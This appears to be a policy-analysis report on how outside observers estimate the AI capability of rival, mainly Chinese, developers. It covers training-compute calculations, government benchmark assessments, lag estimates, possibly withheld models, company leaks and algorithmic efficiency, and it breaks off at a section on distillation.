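A laboratory's publications usually reveal more than the size of its staff. A technical report may contain the numbers needed to calculate a model's training compute, and anyone who can download the model can test it. This helps American observers more than Chinese ones. Epoch AI lists training compute for many Chinese *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download, but has no figure for most recent American models and marks its numbers for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative.

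### Calculating training compute

In pre-training, a model learns to predict text that its developer has divided into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A simple rule gives the approximate compute:

$$\text{training compute} \approx 6 \times \text{active parameters} \times \text{training tokens}$$

For each token, the chips do about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about 4 more, for a total of 6. Most large models are now *mixtures of experts*, which send each token through a small part of the network, so only the parameters in that part, called *active* parameters, count.

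LongCat 2.0, a 2026 model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, makes a good example because Meituan published both numbers. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, gives 1.6 trillion parameters in total, an average of 48 billion active ones, and more than 35 trillion training tokens. The calculation is

$$6 \times (48 \times 10^{9}) \times (35 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.0 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

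That is about the size Wasil and colleagues gave for the most powerful systems of 2024. Mistakenly using all 1.6 trillion parameters would give $3.4 \times 10^{26}$, 33 times too high.

The rule covers only one successful pre-training run. It leaves out some of the computation in that run, such as relating tokens to one another, but the larger omissions are failed runs, small experiments and later training. Cunningham thinks the final run may be a fifth or less of a program's total compute. If that holds for Meituan, developing LongCat took at least $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.

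Training after the pre-training stage can improve a model a great deal without changing the formula's result. In August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 from June. Z.ai attributed all the improvement, including a 50% gain on its own coding test, to additional training after pre-training, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. An observer who calculated only pre-training compute would get the same number for both models.

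Many developers publish only one of the two numbers. Moonshot disclosed that Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters but not how many tokens it trained on. Cunningham assumed the same 35 trillion tokens as LongCat and estimated $2.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, slightly more than the rule alone gives. If Moonshot used 70 trillion, the estimate would double. Outsiders can count the parameters in a downloaded model, but they have to take the developer's word for the number of tokens. Counting is safer than relying on the press, since eWeek gives GLM-5.3's base model 700 billion parameters and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives the model 320 billion.

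### Testing a released model

A foreign government can run an open-weight model on its own machines without the developer's help or knowledge. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, did this with DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. It concluded that V4 was about eight months behind the best American models and performed about as well as GPT-5 (CAISI, 2026).

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
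|---|---|---|
| High-school contest mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 100% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing published software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, not public) | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, not public) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

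DeepSeek looks nearly level on the first three tests and far behind on the others. One reason is that a test can't show much difference between two models that both score above 90%. Developers may also have prepared their models for well-known public tests, which is harder to do for tests they have never seen. Such preparation can't be the whole explanation, because the hacking challenges come from a public platform and show the widest gap.

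CAISI combined the results with a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability $\theta$ and each task a difficulty $\delta$, and the chance of success is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}$$

On CAISI's scale, a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds on a typical task were about 14 times as high. If GPT-5.5 had a 90% chance of solving a task, DeepSeek V4 would have about a 39% chance.

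Three assessments of DeepSeek's V4 show how much the result depends on who chooses the tests. In DeepSeek's published results, V4 matched American models released about two months earlier, but in its own paper the company put the lag at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. CAISI, the third assessor, works for a rival government, which is a reason for caution, but it chose its tests before seeing the results. Outsiders can repeat most of its work, except for PortBench, which it keeps private.

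Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better two months later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that its general abilities matched those of an American model from six months earlier, and its hacking abilities those of one from four months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short hacking tasks and almost seven months behind on long simulated attacks. AISI had found lags of six to ten months for most of 2025.

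*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results for Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, in a simulated attack on a company network. Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. However, the simulated network had no defenders, and a real one might.

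All these scores are minimums, because a model may score higher with better prompting. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai supplied for mathematics problems, and GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower without it. AISI says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly because it didn't look for better ways to prompt them.

Chinese testers have a harder job because the best American models are available only through their developers' online services, where safeguards can block hacking requests. CAISI received versions of three American models with those safeguards turned off. A Chinese agency testing the public versions could easily underestimate what the models can do.

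### Three months behind, or six?

Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed one on general benchmarks. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on a combined index, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Most other estimates fall within this range or slightly above it. They include an average by Epoch AI and an estimate in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) based on the length of tasks a model can complete.

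| Measured by | Model | Skill | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | about 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | about 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | about 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January | General | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Best open-weight models | Length of task | about 4.4 months |
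| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |

All these lags are far smaller than the gap in computing power, partly because developers have found ways to do more with each operation.

Some of the difference between three months and six comes from timing. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, after Barry's analysis, so the two figures describe different models. A lag also grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind a month later. Small differences in score can also make a large difference to the lag. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo scored only 14 points below Kimi K3.1 Pro but was 84 days further behind.

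The measured lag also depends on the choice of tasks. AISI's results suggest that Chinese models fall further behind on long tasks than on short ones. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than in general, so hacking is not always where Chinese models are weakest. But American models made an unusually large jump in hacking ability in April 2026, and an open-weight model that falls just short of the new level is matched to an American model from before the jump. Its lag then looks long even if the difference in ability is small.

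Tuning for benchmarks usually makes a lag look shorter than it is. A developer can train on questions that resemble a popular test, keep the version of the model that scores highest, and publish only the flattering results. Scores then rise faster than the model's ability to do unfamiliar work. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. American developers tune their models too, which offsets some of the effect. Kimi K3.1 Pro may really have narrowed the gap, but a government should see its results on private benchmarks before relying on the three-month figure.

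### Models held back

Test scores are also only a minimum because the developer may have a better model that is unfinished, too expensive to offer to the public, or secret. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached a given score earlier with private models, and this applies on both sides. If $h$ is how long each country's leading laboratory keeps a model before releasing it, then

$$\text{true lag} = \text{released lag} + h_{\text{US}} - h_{\text{China}}$$

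Suppose Chinese laboratories release comparable models three months after American ones. If American laboratories hold finished models for four months before release and Chinese laboratories hold theirs for one, the true lag is six months. If the holding times are reversed, there is no lag. These holding times are invented, and outsiders rarely know the real ones.

In July 2026, ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* considered what Beijing would do with a Chinese equivalent of Claude Mythos Preview, the model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic had restricted to selected organizations in April. It describes three scenarios for a fictional Z.ai model called GLM 6. In the first, Z.ai publishes the model as usual. In the second, the government gives ministries and trusted companies access first. In the third, the security services keep the full model and Z.ai publishes a deliberately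 weakened version. In that case, foreigners hear rumors but have no proof that the full model is anything special until a wave of cyberattacks begins.

Four members of ChinaTalk's staff put the probability of the secret scenario at 10%, 15%, 20% and 45%. Irene Zhang, who gave the highest figure, argued that a model is easier to hide than a mine or a factory, and that China kept its early nuclear and missile work secret for years. She thought personnel would be the main difficulty, because China has few star AI researchers and they know one another. Her colleagues doubted that Beijing would want to take over work that private companies were doing well.

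Events since July fit the other scenarios better. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights after holding them back for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete cyberattacks on its own. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Its release is good evidence that Beijing wasn't keeping every such model secret in August, but weak evidence about the next model, especially since the release itself might persuade Beijing to be stricter.

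Test results could reveal that a developer had weakened the public version of a model. Hacking draws on many of the same skills as programming, so a model that programs very well but hacks badly would be suspicious. GLM-5.2 didn't fit that pattern, since its hacking was closer to the American frontier than its general abilities were. Looking for unexplained compute is less promising. If a final run takes a fifth of a program's compute, a second, secret run of the same size would add at most about 20% to the total, well within the error of most chip counts.

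### Flyorov and the missing papers

Early in 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, then serving in the air force, looked through recent American and British journals in a library in Voronezh. Two years earlier, he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own, and he wanted to see how other physicists had responded. He found almost nothing about fission, and the best-known scientists in the field had stopped publishing on it. He concluded that they were working on a bomb in secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet program. He was right about the Americans, although Soviet spies had reported on British bomb research the year before.

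Flyorov's inference was strong because fission had recently been one of the most exciting subjects in physics, and academic physicists had strong reasons to publish. War work on other problems, such as radar, could have explained some of the missing papers, but hardly such a complete silence on one subject. If, to use invented numbers, the silence had a 90% chance of occurring with a secret program and a 5% chance without one, the likelihood ratio would be 18.

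AI companies often stop publishing to keep their methods from competitors. If the chance of silence about a training method is 90% under a secret state project and 70% under ordinary commercial secrecy, silence is only about 1.3 times as likely under the secret project. AI researchers also publish far more papers than nuclear physicists did in 1940, so a few missing papers are harder to notice. A careful government could also let its researchers keep publishing harmless work, as Z.ai does in ChinaTalk's secret scenario.

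Observers can still look for a topic that several competing companies stop publishing on at the same time, while their researchers continue to publish on other subjects. Commercial secrecy would explain that less well, because rivals have no obvious reason to stop together. The International Atomic Energy Agency already collects and analyzes scientific papers systematically to help detect undeclared nuclear work, and Scher thinks the practice could easily be adapted to AI. It would work best against people who publish openly, since a secret project can avoid publishing.

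### Company claims and leaks

Companies also reveal information in interviews, press releases and private meetings. An outsider has to ask what the speaker gains if people believe a claim, and whether anyone can check any of it against evidence the speaker doesn't control.

In July 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, answered investors' questions for about four hours, and a transcript later spread online. According to Cunningham, Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek paused its next fundraising round and that Liang was frustrated by the leak. That reaction suggests the transcript is at least partly genuine. Liang may still have exaggerated, because he was trying to raise money.

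Liang reportedly said DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's recent B-series chips. The claim is more believable because it isn't an especially flattering thing to tell investors. Cunningham checked the four-to-one ratio against his own estimates.

| Measure | Ascend 950DTs needed to match one Nvidia GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory size and speed | about 2 |
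| Answering users | about 3 |
| Raw calculating speed | about 5 |
| Training a frontier model | 8 to 10 |

Liang's ratio is therefore reasonable for answering users but much too generous for training, where 16,000 of these chips would be worth only 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s. An analyst who used "4,000 Nvidia chips" to calculate training compute would overestimate it by a factor of two or more.

Claims about training on Chinese chips can also be true but misleading, because "training" covers several stages. Reuters reported that Huawei's chips had done some of the training of DeepSeek V4. In much of the later training, the model generates many answers for other programs to score. This is similar to answering users, and it suits Huawei's chips fairly well. Cunningham concludes that 16,000 of these chips could plausibly handle much of DeepSeek's later training as well as its current users. Neither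 the transcript nor Huawei's statements establish that V4's pre-training ran on Huawei's chips.

Meituan says it trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese chips without having to return to an earlier saved version of the model. It also disclosed that each chip had less memory than Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H800 and that memory was the main bottleneck. That rules out Huawei's 910C and 950 series and suggests Meituan used the older 910B, which has 64 gigabytes, or a similar chip. Assuming the 910B reached 30% of its peak speed, as Huawei has reported for another large run, and allowing for interruptions, Cunningham estimates that the run needed 1.7 million chip-days, or about a month on 50,000 chips.

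The claim is therefore consistent with the compute formula, the size of the cluster and what outsiders know about the chips. Meituan also volunteered that its chips ran short of memory, which a company inventing a success would be less likely to do. But it hasn't published how long the run took, how often chips failed or how much of the chips' speed it used, and nobody outside the company has confirmed the account. LongCat's test results are also well below those of the best American models, so even if the claim is true, it doesn't show that Chinese chips can train a frontier model.

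"Domestic" is also ambiguous. If Meituan used 910Bs with dies made by TSMC, like the samples outsiders had examined by 2025, the run is evidence of Meituan's engineering skill but not of what China's own factories can produce.

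## Why equal compute does not mean equal capability

An observer who knew exactly how many chips a rival had could still badly misjudge its models. Getting from a chip count to an estimate of capability takes four assumptions:

1. The chip count is right.
2. The rival spends a known share of its chips' time on training its best model.
3. It runs the chips at as high a fraction of their peak speed as other developers do.
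4. Its algorithms and training data are as efficient as theirs.

If all four assumptions hold, a rival with as many chips as an American laboratory should have a model of about the same quality. The chip count is often uncertain. For instance, the top of Epoch AI's 90% interval for chips smuggled into China is 2.4 times the median estimate. Even a perfect count would leave the other three assumptions untested.

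### Effective compute

*Algorithmic efficiency* is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. If a reference developer needs $10^{26}$ FLOP to reach some level and a rival gets there with $2.5 \times 10^{25}$, the rival is four times as efficient. *Effective compute* is physical compute multiplied by relative efficiency, or the compute that the reference developer would need to train an equally good model. For a developer's final training run,

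$$C_{\text{eff}} = N \times P \times t \times s \times u \times e$$

Here $N$ is the number of H100 equivalents, $P$ is an H100's peak speed, $t$ is the length of the period, and $s$ is the share of the fleet's time that goes to the final run. *Utilization*, $u$, is the fraction of peak speed the chips reach during that run, and $e$ is algorithmic efficiency relative to the reference developer.

Suppose laboratories A and B each have 100,000 H100e for a year. At peak speed, each fleet could do about $3.2 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. The other numbers in this example are invented.

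| | A | B, if more efficient | B, if less efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time on the final run | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Utilization | 35% | 20% | 20% |
| Size of the run | $5.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP | $6.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP | $6.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP |
| Efficiency relative to A | 1 | 3 | 1/3 |
| Effective compute | $5.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP | $1.9 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP | $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP |

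The two runs are almost the same size because B's larger share makes up for its lower utilization. But B's effective compute could be 3.4 times A's or less than half of A's, and an observer couldn't tell which from B's buildings or power lines.

### From a fleet of chips to one training run

Developers rarely publish how they divide their compute, but two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose some of this information when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much of each company's spending on research and development compute went to the final training runs of its released models. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024. Most of the rest went to experiments, generating training data, and models that the companies never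 released.

MiniMax's share depends heavily on the training cost of its video generator, Hailuo 02, which could have been between $5 million and $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers the share to about 12%, but this figure is too low because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo.

These shares also leave out the chips used to serve users. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If its final training runs still took about 10% of the research half, they used only about 5% of its total compute.

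A national compute total also has to be divided among developers. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, calculated that the Ascend chips Huawei was expected to make in 2025 could in theory do about $10^{28}$ FLOP a year. They still doubted that this was enough for a leading model, because dozens of developers were competing for compute, much of it went to serving users, and large Huawei clusters had a history of poor utilization. The table illustrates their argument with example numbers.

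| Step | What remains |
|---|---|
| All the chips at peak speed for a year | $10^{28}$ FLOP |
| One of 24 equal developers | $4.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP |
| Half for research | $2.1 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP |
| 15% of that for the final run | $3.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP |
| 20% utilization | $6.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP |

The average developer's final training run uses 1/1,600 of the national compute total. Meituan's LongCat 2.0 used more, about $10^{25}$ FLOP on Chinese chips, so an estimate based on an average developer can be too low for the best-supplied one. A government could also make the run 48 times larger without adding chips if it gave them all to one developer and stopped serving users, provided the software could handle a cluster that size.

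Utilization is hard to estimate even for familiar chips. An H100 reaches 70 to 75% of its peak on the large matrix multiplications that make up most of training, in tests that Blablová and Rahman cite. In a full run, the chips also wait for data and for one another, and Denain and Wu assume only 15 to 35% for clusters of H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. Utilization is even lower in reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Denain and Wu give 5 to 20% in their main text and 1 to 10% in their appendix.

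DeepSeek's finding that Huawei's 910C performed about 60% as well as an H100 can also be read in two ways. Blablová and Rahman took this as 60% of the H100's peak, which means the 910C reached about 80% of its own peak, a higher fraction than the H100 reaches. If DeepSeek instead compared the speeds the two chips achieved, the 910C reached only 56 to 60% of its peak. Huawei's weaker software and networking would lower the figure further in a large cluster.

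### How fast efficiency improves

Most research on algorithmic efficiency measures how fast it improves. An observer can use that rate to work out how much more compute a rival needs if it uses older methods. If efficiency triples every year, a developer whose methods are six months behind needs 1.7 times as much compute for the same result, and it needs 3.2 times as much if efficiency improves tenfold a year.

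Estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress differ enormously, mostly because they measure different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds training data and model size fixed, which leaves out much of what developers improve. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute any model has needed so far to reach each level of capability. Epoch AI's best guess, from a February 2026 survey of the literature, includes gains from better data and from all stages of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* relies on a 2024 study.

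| Estimate | Improvement per year |
|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× |
| International AI Safety Report | 2 to 6× |
| Epoch AI | 10× (80% interval 2 to 50×) |
| MIRI | about 60× |

MIRI's rate is most relevant to a developer that is catching up, since that developer knows a level of capability is reachable and can often find out how others reached it. A developer at the frontier has nobody to copy, so an observer who applied the 60× rate to a leading laboratory would greatly overestimate its progress.

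All these estimates rest on little data. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models implies that efficiency improves by a factor of $5^{12}$, or 244 million, every year. Epoch AI presents this as an obvious outlier, but its more careful estimates also rest on few models. One of its studies assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time, and a critic calculated that this assumption could have inflated the estimated rate of improvement by a factor of up to nine.

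In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) found the same weakness while studying whether AI could speed up AI research in a self-sustaining way. The rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the answer, more than all other inputs combined.

### How much developers differ

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared developers directly. They collected the training compute of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. They then fitted an equation that splits each model's score $y$ into separate contributions:

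$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log c + \delta_{\text{period}} + \nu_{\text{developer}} + \varepsilon_{\text{model}}$$

The contributions come from training compute ($c$), the period when the model came out, the developer, and factors specific to that model. Ten times as much compute raises the left-hand side by 0.79, which would raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%.

Some developers got far more out of their compute than others. DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, and Microsoft was 60 times as efficient. Microsoft's figure probably reflects the kind of model it makes as well as its skill. Its small Phi models learned largely from text written by other models, and training small models on carefully prepared material can make a company look extremely efficient on an exam.

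Models from the same developer also varied widely. After accounting for developer and date, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. On a mathematics test, the ratio was 186. A laboratory's record is therefore a weak guide to its next model, and perhaps a weaker one to any single skill the laboratory may have specially trained for.

At the frontier, though, Mertens and colleagues found that compute explained 80 to 90% of performance. The best models' training compute grew almost 5,000-fold over the period, while progress shared by all developers was worth a factor of only 7.5. Compute therefore explains very well why the best models of 2025 beat those of 2023. But when two rivals have the same amount of compute, the compute term in the equation is identical for both, so any difference between them has to come from the other terms.

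### Gains that need scale

Some methods save more compute in large runs than in small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier estimate that language models had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without many of the improvements from those years. The improvements they tested together cut compute by less than a factor of 10, and they judged that others in the literature added less than another factor of 10, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

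Gundlach and colleagues found the missing gains mainly in two changes. The first was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to the Transformers that nearly all language models now use. A Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach an easy accuracy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder target that required a bigger run. The second was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, which also helps more at large scale. When the researchers extrapolated to the largest runs of 2023, the two changes made up 88% of the gains they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale.

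If this is right, a rival with few chips gains less from the same published method than one with many. Part of an apparent advantage in algorithms then comes from having more compute, and an efficiency figure measured on small models may not hold for large ones.

The conclusion extrapolates from experiments that stopped at $10^{18}$ FLOP to runs 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI also points out that models improved a good deal in the year before its survey without much growth in training compute, which dependence on scale can't explain. It thinks better data is the likelier cause. Data is harder for outsiders to track than chips, although spending on it can sometimes be traced. Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2025.

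### Why falling prices are a different measure

People often quote a much larger figure for AI's efficiency gains. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

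The price of running a finished model falls for reasons unrelated to training. Chips improve, and competition reduces profit margins. Roodman and Bye found that the price falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new and 4.7-fold a year two years later, and they suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium before competitors arrive. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to remove these effects by looking only at open models and dividing out the falling price of hardware. It found that prices had dropped 5- to 10-fold a year, and that algorithmic efficiency accounted for about 3-fold of that, though this measures efficiency in running models rather than training them.

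An observer who mistook the 13-fold annual price decline for training efficiency would expect a rival to need 169 times less training compute after two years. If training efficiency actually improved 3-fold a year, the rival would need only 9 times less, and the observer would overestimate its effective compute by a factor of about 19.

### From an error factor to months

Suppose an observer knows a rival's training compute within a factor of 2.4 and its algorithmic efficiency within a factor of 3. If the two errors are independent, they combine on a logarithmic scale:

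$$F = e^{\sqrt{(\ln 2.4)^2 + (\ln 3)^2}} \approx 4.1$$

To express this in time, the observer needs the yearly growth factor $g$ of effective compute at the frontier:

$$\text{error in months} = 12 \times \frac{\ln F}{\ln g}$$

CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites Epoch AI estimates that compute grows 4.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold, for a combined growth of 13.8-fold a year. At that rate, a 4.1-fold error equals about 6.4 months of progress. Using the International AI Safety Report's figures, 5-fold for compute and 2 to 6-fold for efficiency, it equals between five and seven months. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The error is therefore about as large as the lag, and a rival that seems to be six months behind could be level or a year behind.

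The next table shows how the error changes with other assumptions, always at a growth rate of 13.8.

| What the observer knows | Combined error | In months |
|---|---|---|
| Compute within 2.4×, efficiency within 3× | 4.1× | 6.4 |
| The same, with both errors in the same direction | 7.2× | 9.0 |
| Compute exactly, efficiency within 3× | 3.0× | 5.0 |
| Compute within 2.4×, efficiency within 6.4× | 7.8× | 9.4 |

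Knowing the rival's compute exactly improves the estimate by less than a month and a half. Better information about efficiency would help more. The 6.4 in the last row comes from the 41-fold range that Mertens and colleagues found among models from one developer, which is a factor of 6.4 on either side of the middle. This factor is probably too pessimistic for a frontier model, because their sample included many small, specialized models.

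If the factor of 2.4 covers only the chip count, the observer must also allow for uncertainty in utilization and the share of time spent on the final run. Adding an independent factor of 1.5 for each raises the combined error only from 4.1 to 4.6, because the largest errors dominate. Independence is again the weakest assumption, since mistaking Huawei chips for Nvidia ones would inflate the estimates of both chip count and utilization.

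### DeepSeek in January 2025

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. Within a week, its app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion of its market value in a single day. Much of the excitement was about a training cost of $5.576 million. DeepSeek had reported that figure in its paper on V3, the model on which it built R1, based on 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s at an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

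The figure covered V3's official training run but left out earlier experiments, salaries, data and the additional training that turned V3 into R1. It was based on an assumed rental price, so it did not measure what DeepSeek and its parent company had paid for their hardware. According to CSIS, SemiAnalysis estimated that the two companies had spent $1.63 billion on servers and had 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s and 10,000 older A100s. V3's run would have taken less than 12 days on 10,000 H800s.

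Researchers at American universities soon reproduced some of DeepSeek's results, which some commentators had dismissed as propaganda. CSIS concluded that DeepSeek's gains were real and in line with the existing trend, and that the only surprise was that a Chinese laboratory had made them. American companies had already discovered some of DeepSeek's methods privately, but others were new. Many of the methods compensate for slow connections between chips, the H800's main handicap, so DeepSeek very probably did use H800s, though it may have used banned chips as well.

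The description "on trend" is harder to defend for R1 than for V3. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train. Its speculative guess for OpenAI's o1 is $4 \times 10^{25}$, ten times as much. R1 came close to o1 on some benchmarks four months after o1's first release, but even if efficiency improves tenfold a year, four months of progress would cut the compute needed by only a factor of 2.2. The guess for o1 may be too high, or R1 may have been further behind than its scores suggested. DeepSeek may also have saved compute by learning from OpenAI's example.

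The episode is also a rough test of chip counting. SemiAnalysis's figures for DeepSeek come to about 28,000 H100e, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 386,000 at the end of 2024, or 14 times as many. If everything else had been equal, that ratio would have put DeepSeek about a year behind. CSIS judged R1 and V3 broadly comparable to the best American models of mid-2024, which is a lag of about half a year. The estimate based on chips was therefore off by about six months, close to the error calculated above. This is only one case, though, and the count of DeepSeek's chips relies on anonymous sources.

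### The case for counting compute anyway

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that compute is still the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier. If a laboratory with few chips invents better methods, one with many chips can adopt them too, and if both improve equally, a tenfold gap in compute remains tenfold. Leading companies tend to use efficiency gains to build smarter models rather than to cut costs, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said.

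In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, Luong (2026) credits China's open approach with keeping its laboratories close to the frontier despite limited compute. Most of them publish their models' weights and code, so they can build on one another's work. American laboratories can read the same publications while keeping many of their own methods private, so openness may even favor the side with more chips.

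New methods also need large-scale tests. MiniMax and Z.ai can learn a great deal from the leaders but still spend most of their research compute on work other than final training runs. Copying takes time as well. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months and with about half the compute, scoring 80% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. Even a laboratory that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a new model with it.

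Epoch AI treats training on a stronger model's outputs as a partial exception, since it helps followers much more than leaders. It guesses that such training shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold but doesn't close it.

The record of released models is consistent with this argument. If effective compute grows 13.8-fold a year, an average lag of seven months corresponds to a 4.6-fold gap in effective compute. If the typical gap in physical compute was about tenfold, Chinese developers got roughly twice as much effective compute from each operation, counting all sources of efficiency, and were still behind. The argument is convincing for gaps of about tenfold, but it helps little when two rivals have similar amounts of compute, because a threefold difference in efficiency would then decide which of them leads.

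An observer can also use compute to estimate a ceiling on a rival's capability, which requires less guesswork about the rival itself. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 model versions to estimate the scores the best developers can reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. A rival with that much compute probably won't do much better unless it has found a new method. The ceiling moves as methods improve, so the observer has to keep updating the estimate.

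### How widely a rival can use its models

Compute estimates are most reliable for judging how many copies of a model a rival can run. Running a model for millions of people takes chips and memory, however little compute was used to train it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. If half of them served its roughly one billion users, each served about 1,150 people. A rival with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s could offer a similar service to around 115 million people, or fewer if it also used some of them to train new models.

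AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, need much more computing per user than a chatbot. Epoch AI calculates in *The finances of AI* that the memory shipped worldwide through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. A rival with 1% of that memory could therefore run between 330,000 and 1.7 million frontier agents. Even this wide range would rule out a claim that the rival was running ten million frontier agents.

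The capacity to run AI agents depends on memory and on the connections between chips as well as on calculating speed, so speed alone is the wrong measure of it. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its total calculating speed grew only 2.6-fold. An observer who tracked only speed would have underestimated the growth in capacity by a factor of 1.8.

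## Capability gained by distillation

A developer can also raise its effective compute by distilling a model that a competitor paid to train. In *distillation*, the developer trains its own model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. An observer who knows only the student's scores and the developer's chips will overestimate the developer's algorithms.

### From the teacher's answers to a student model

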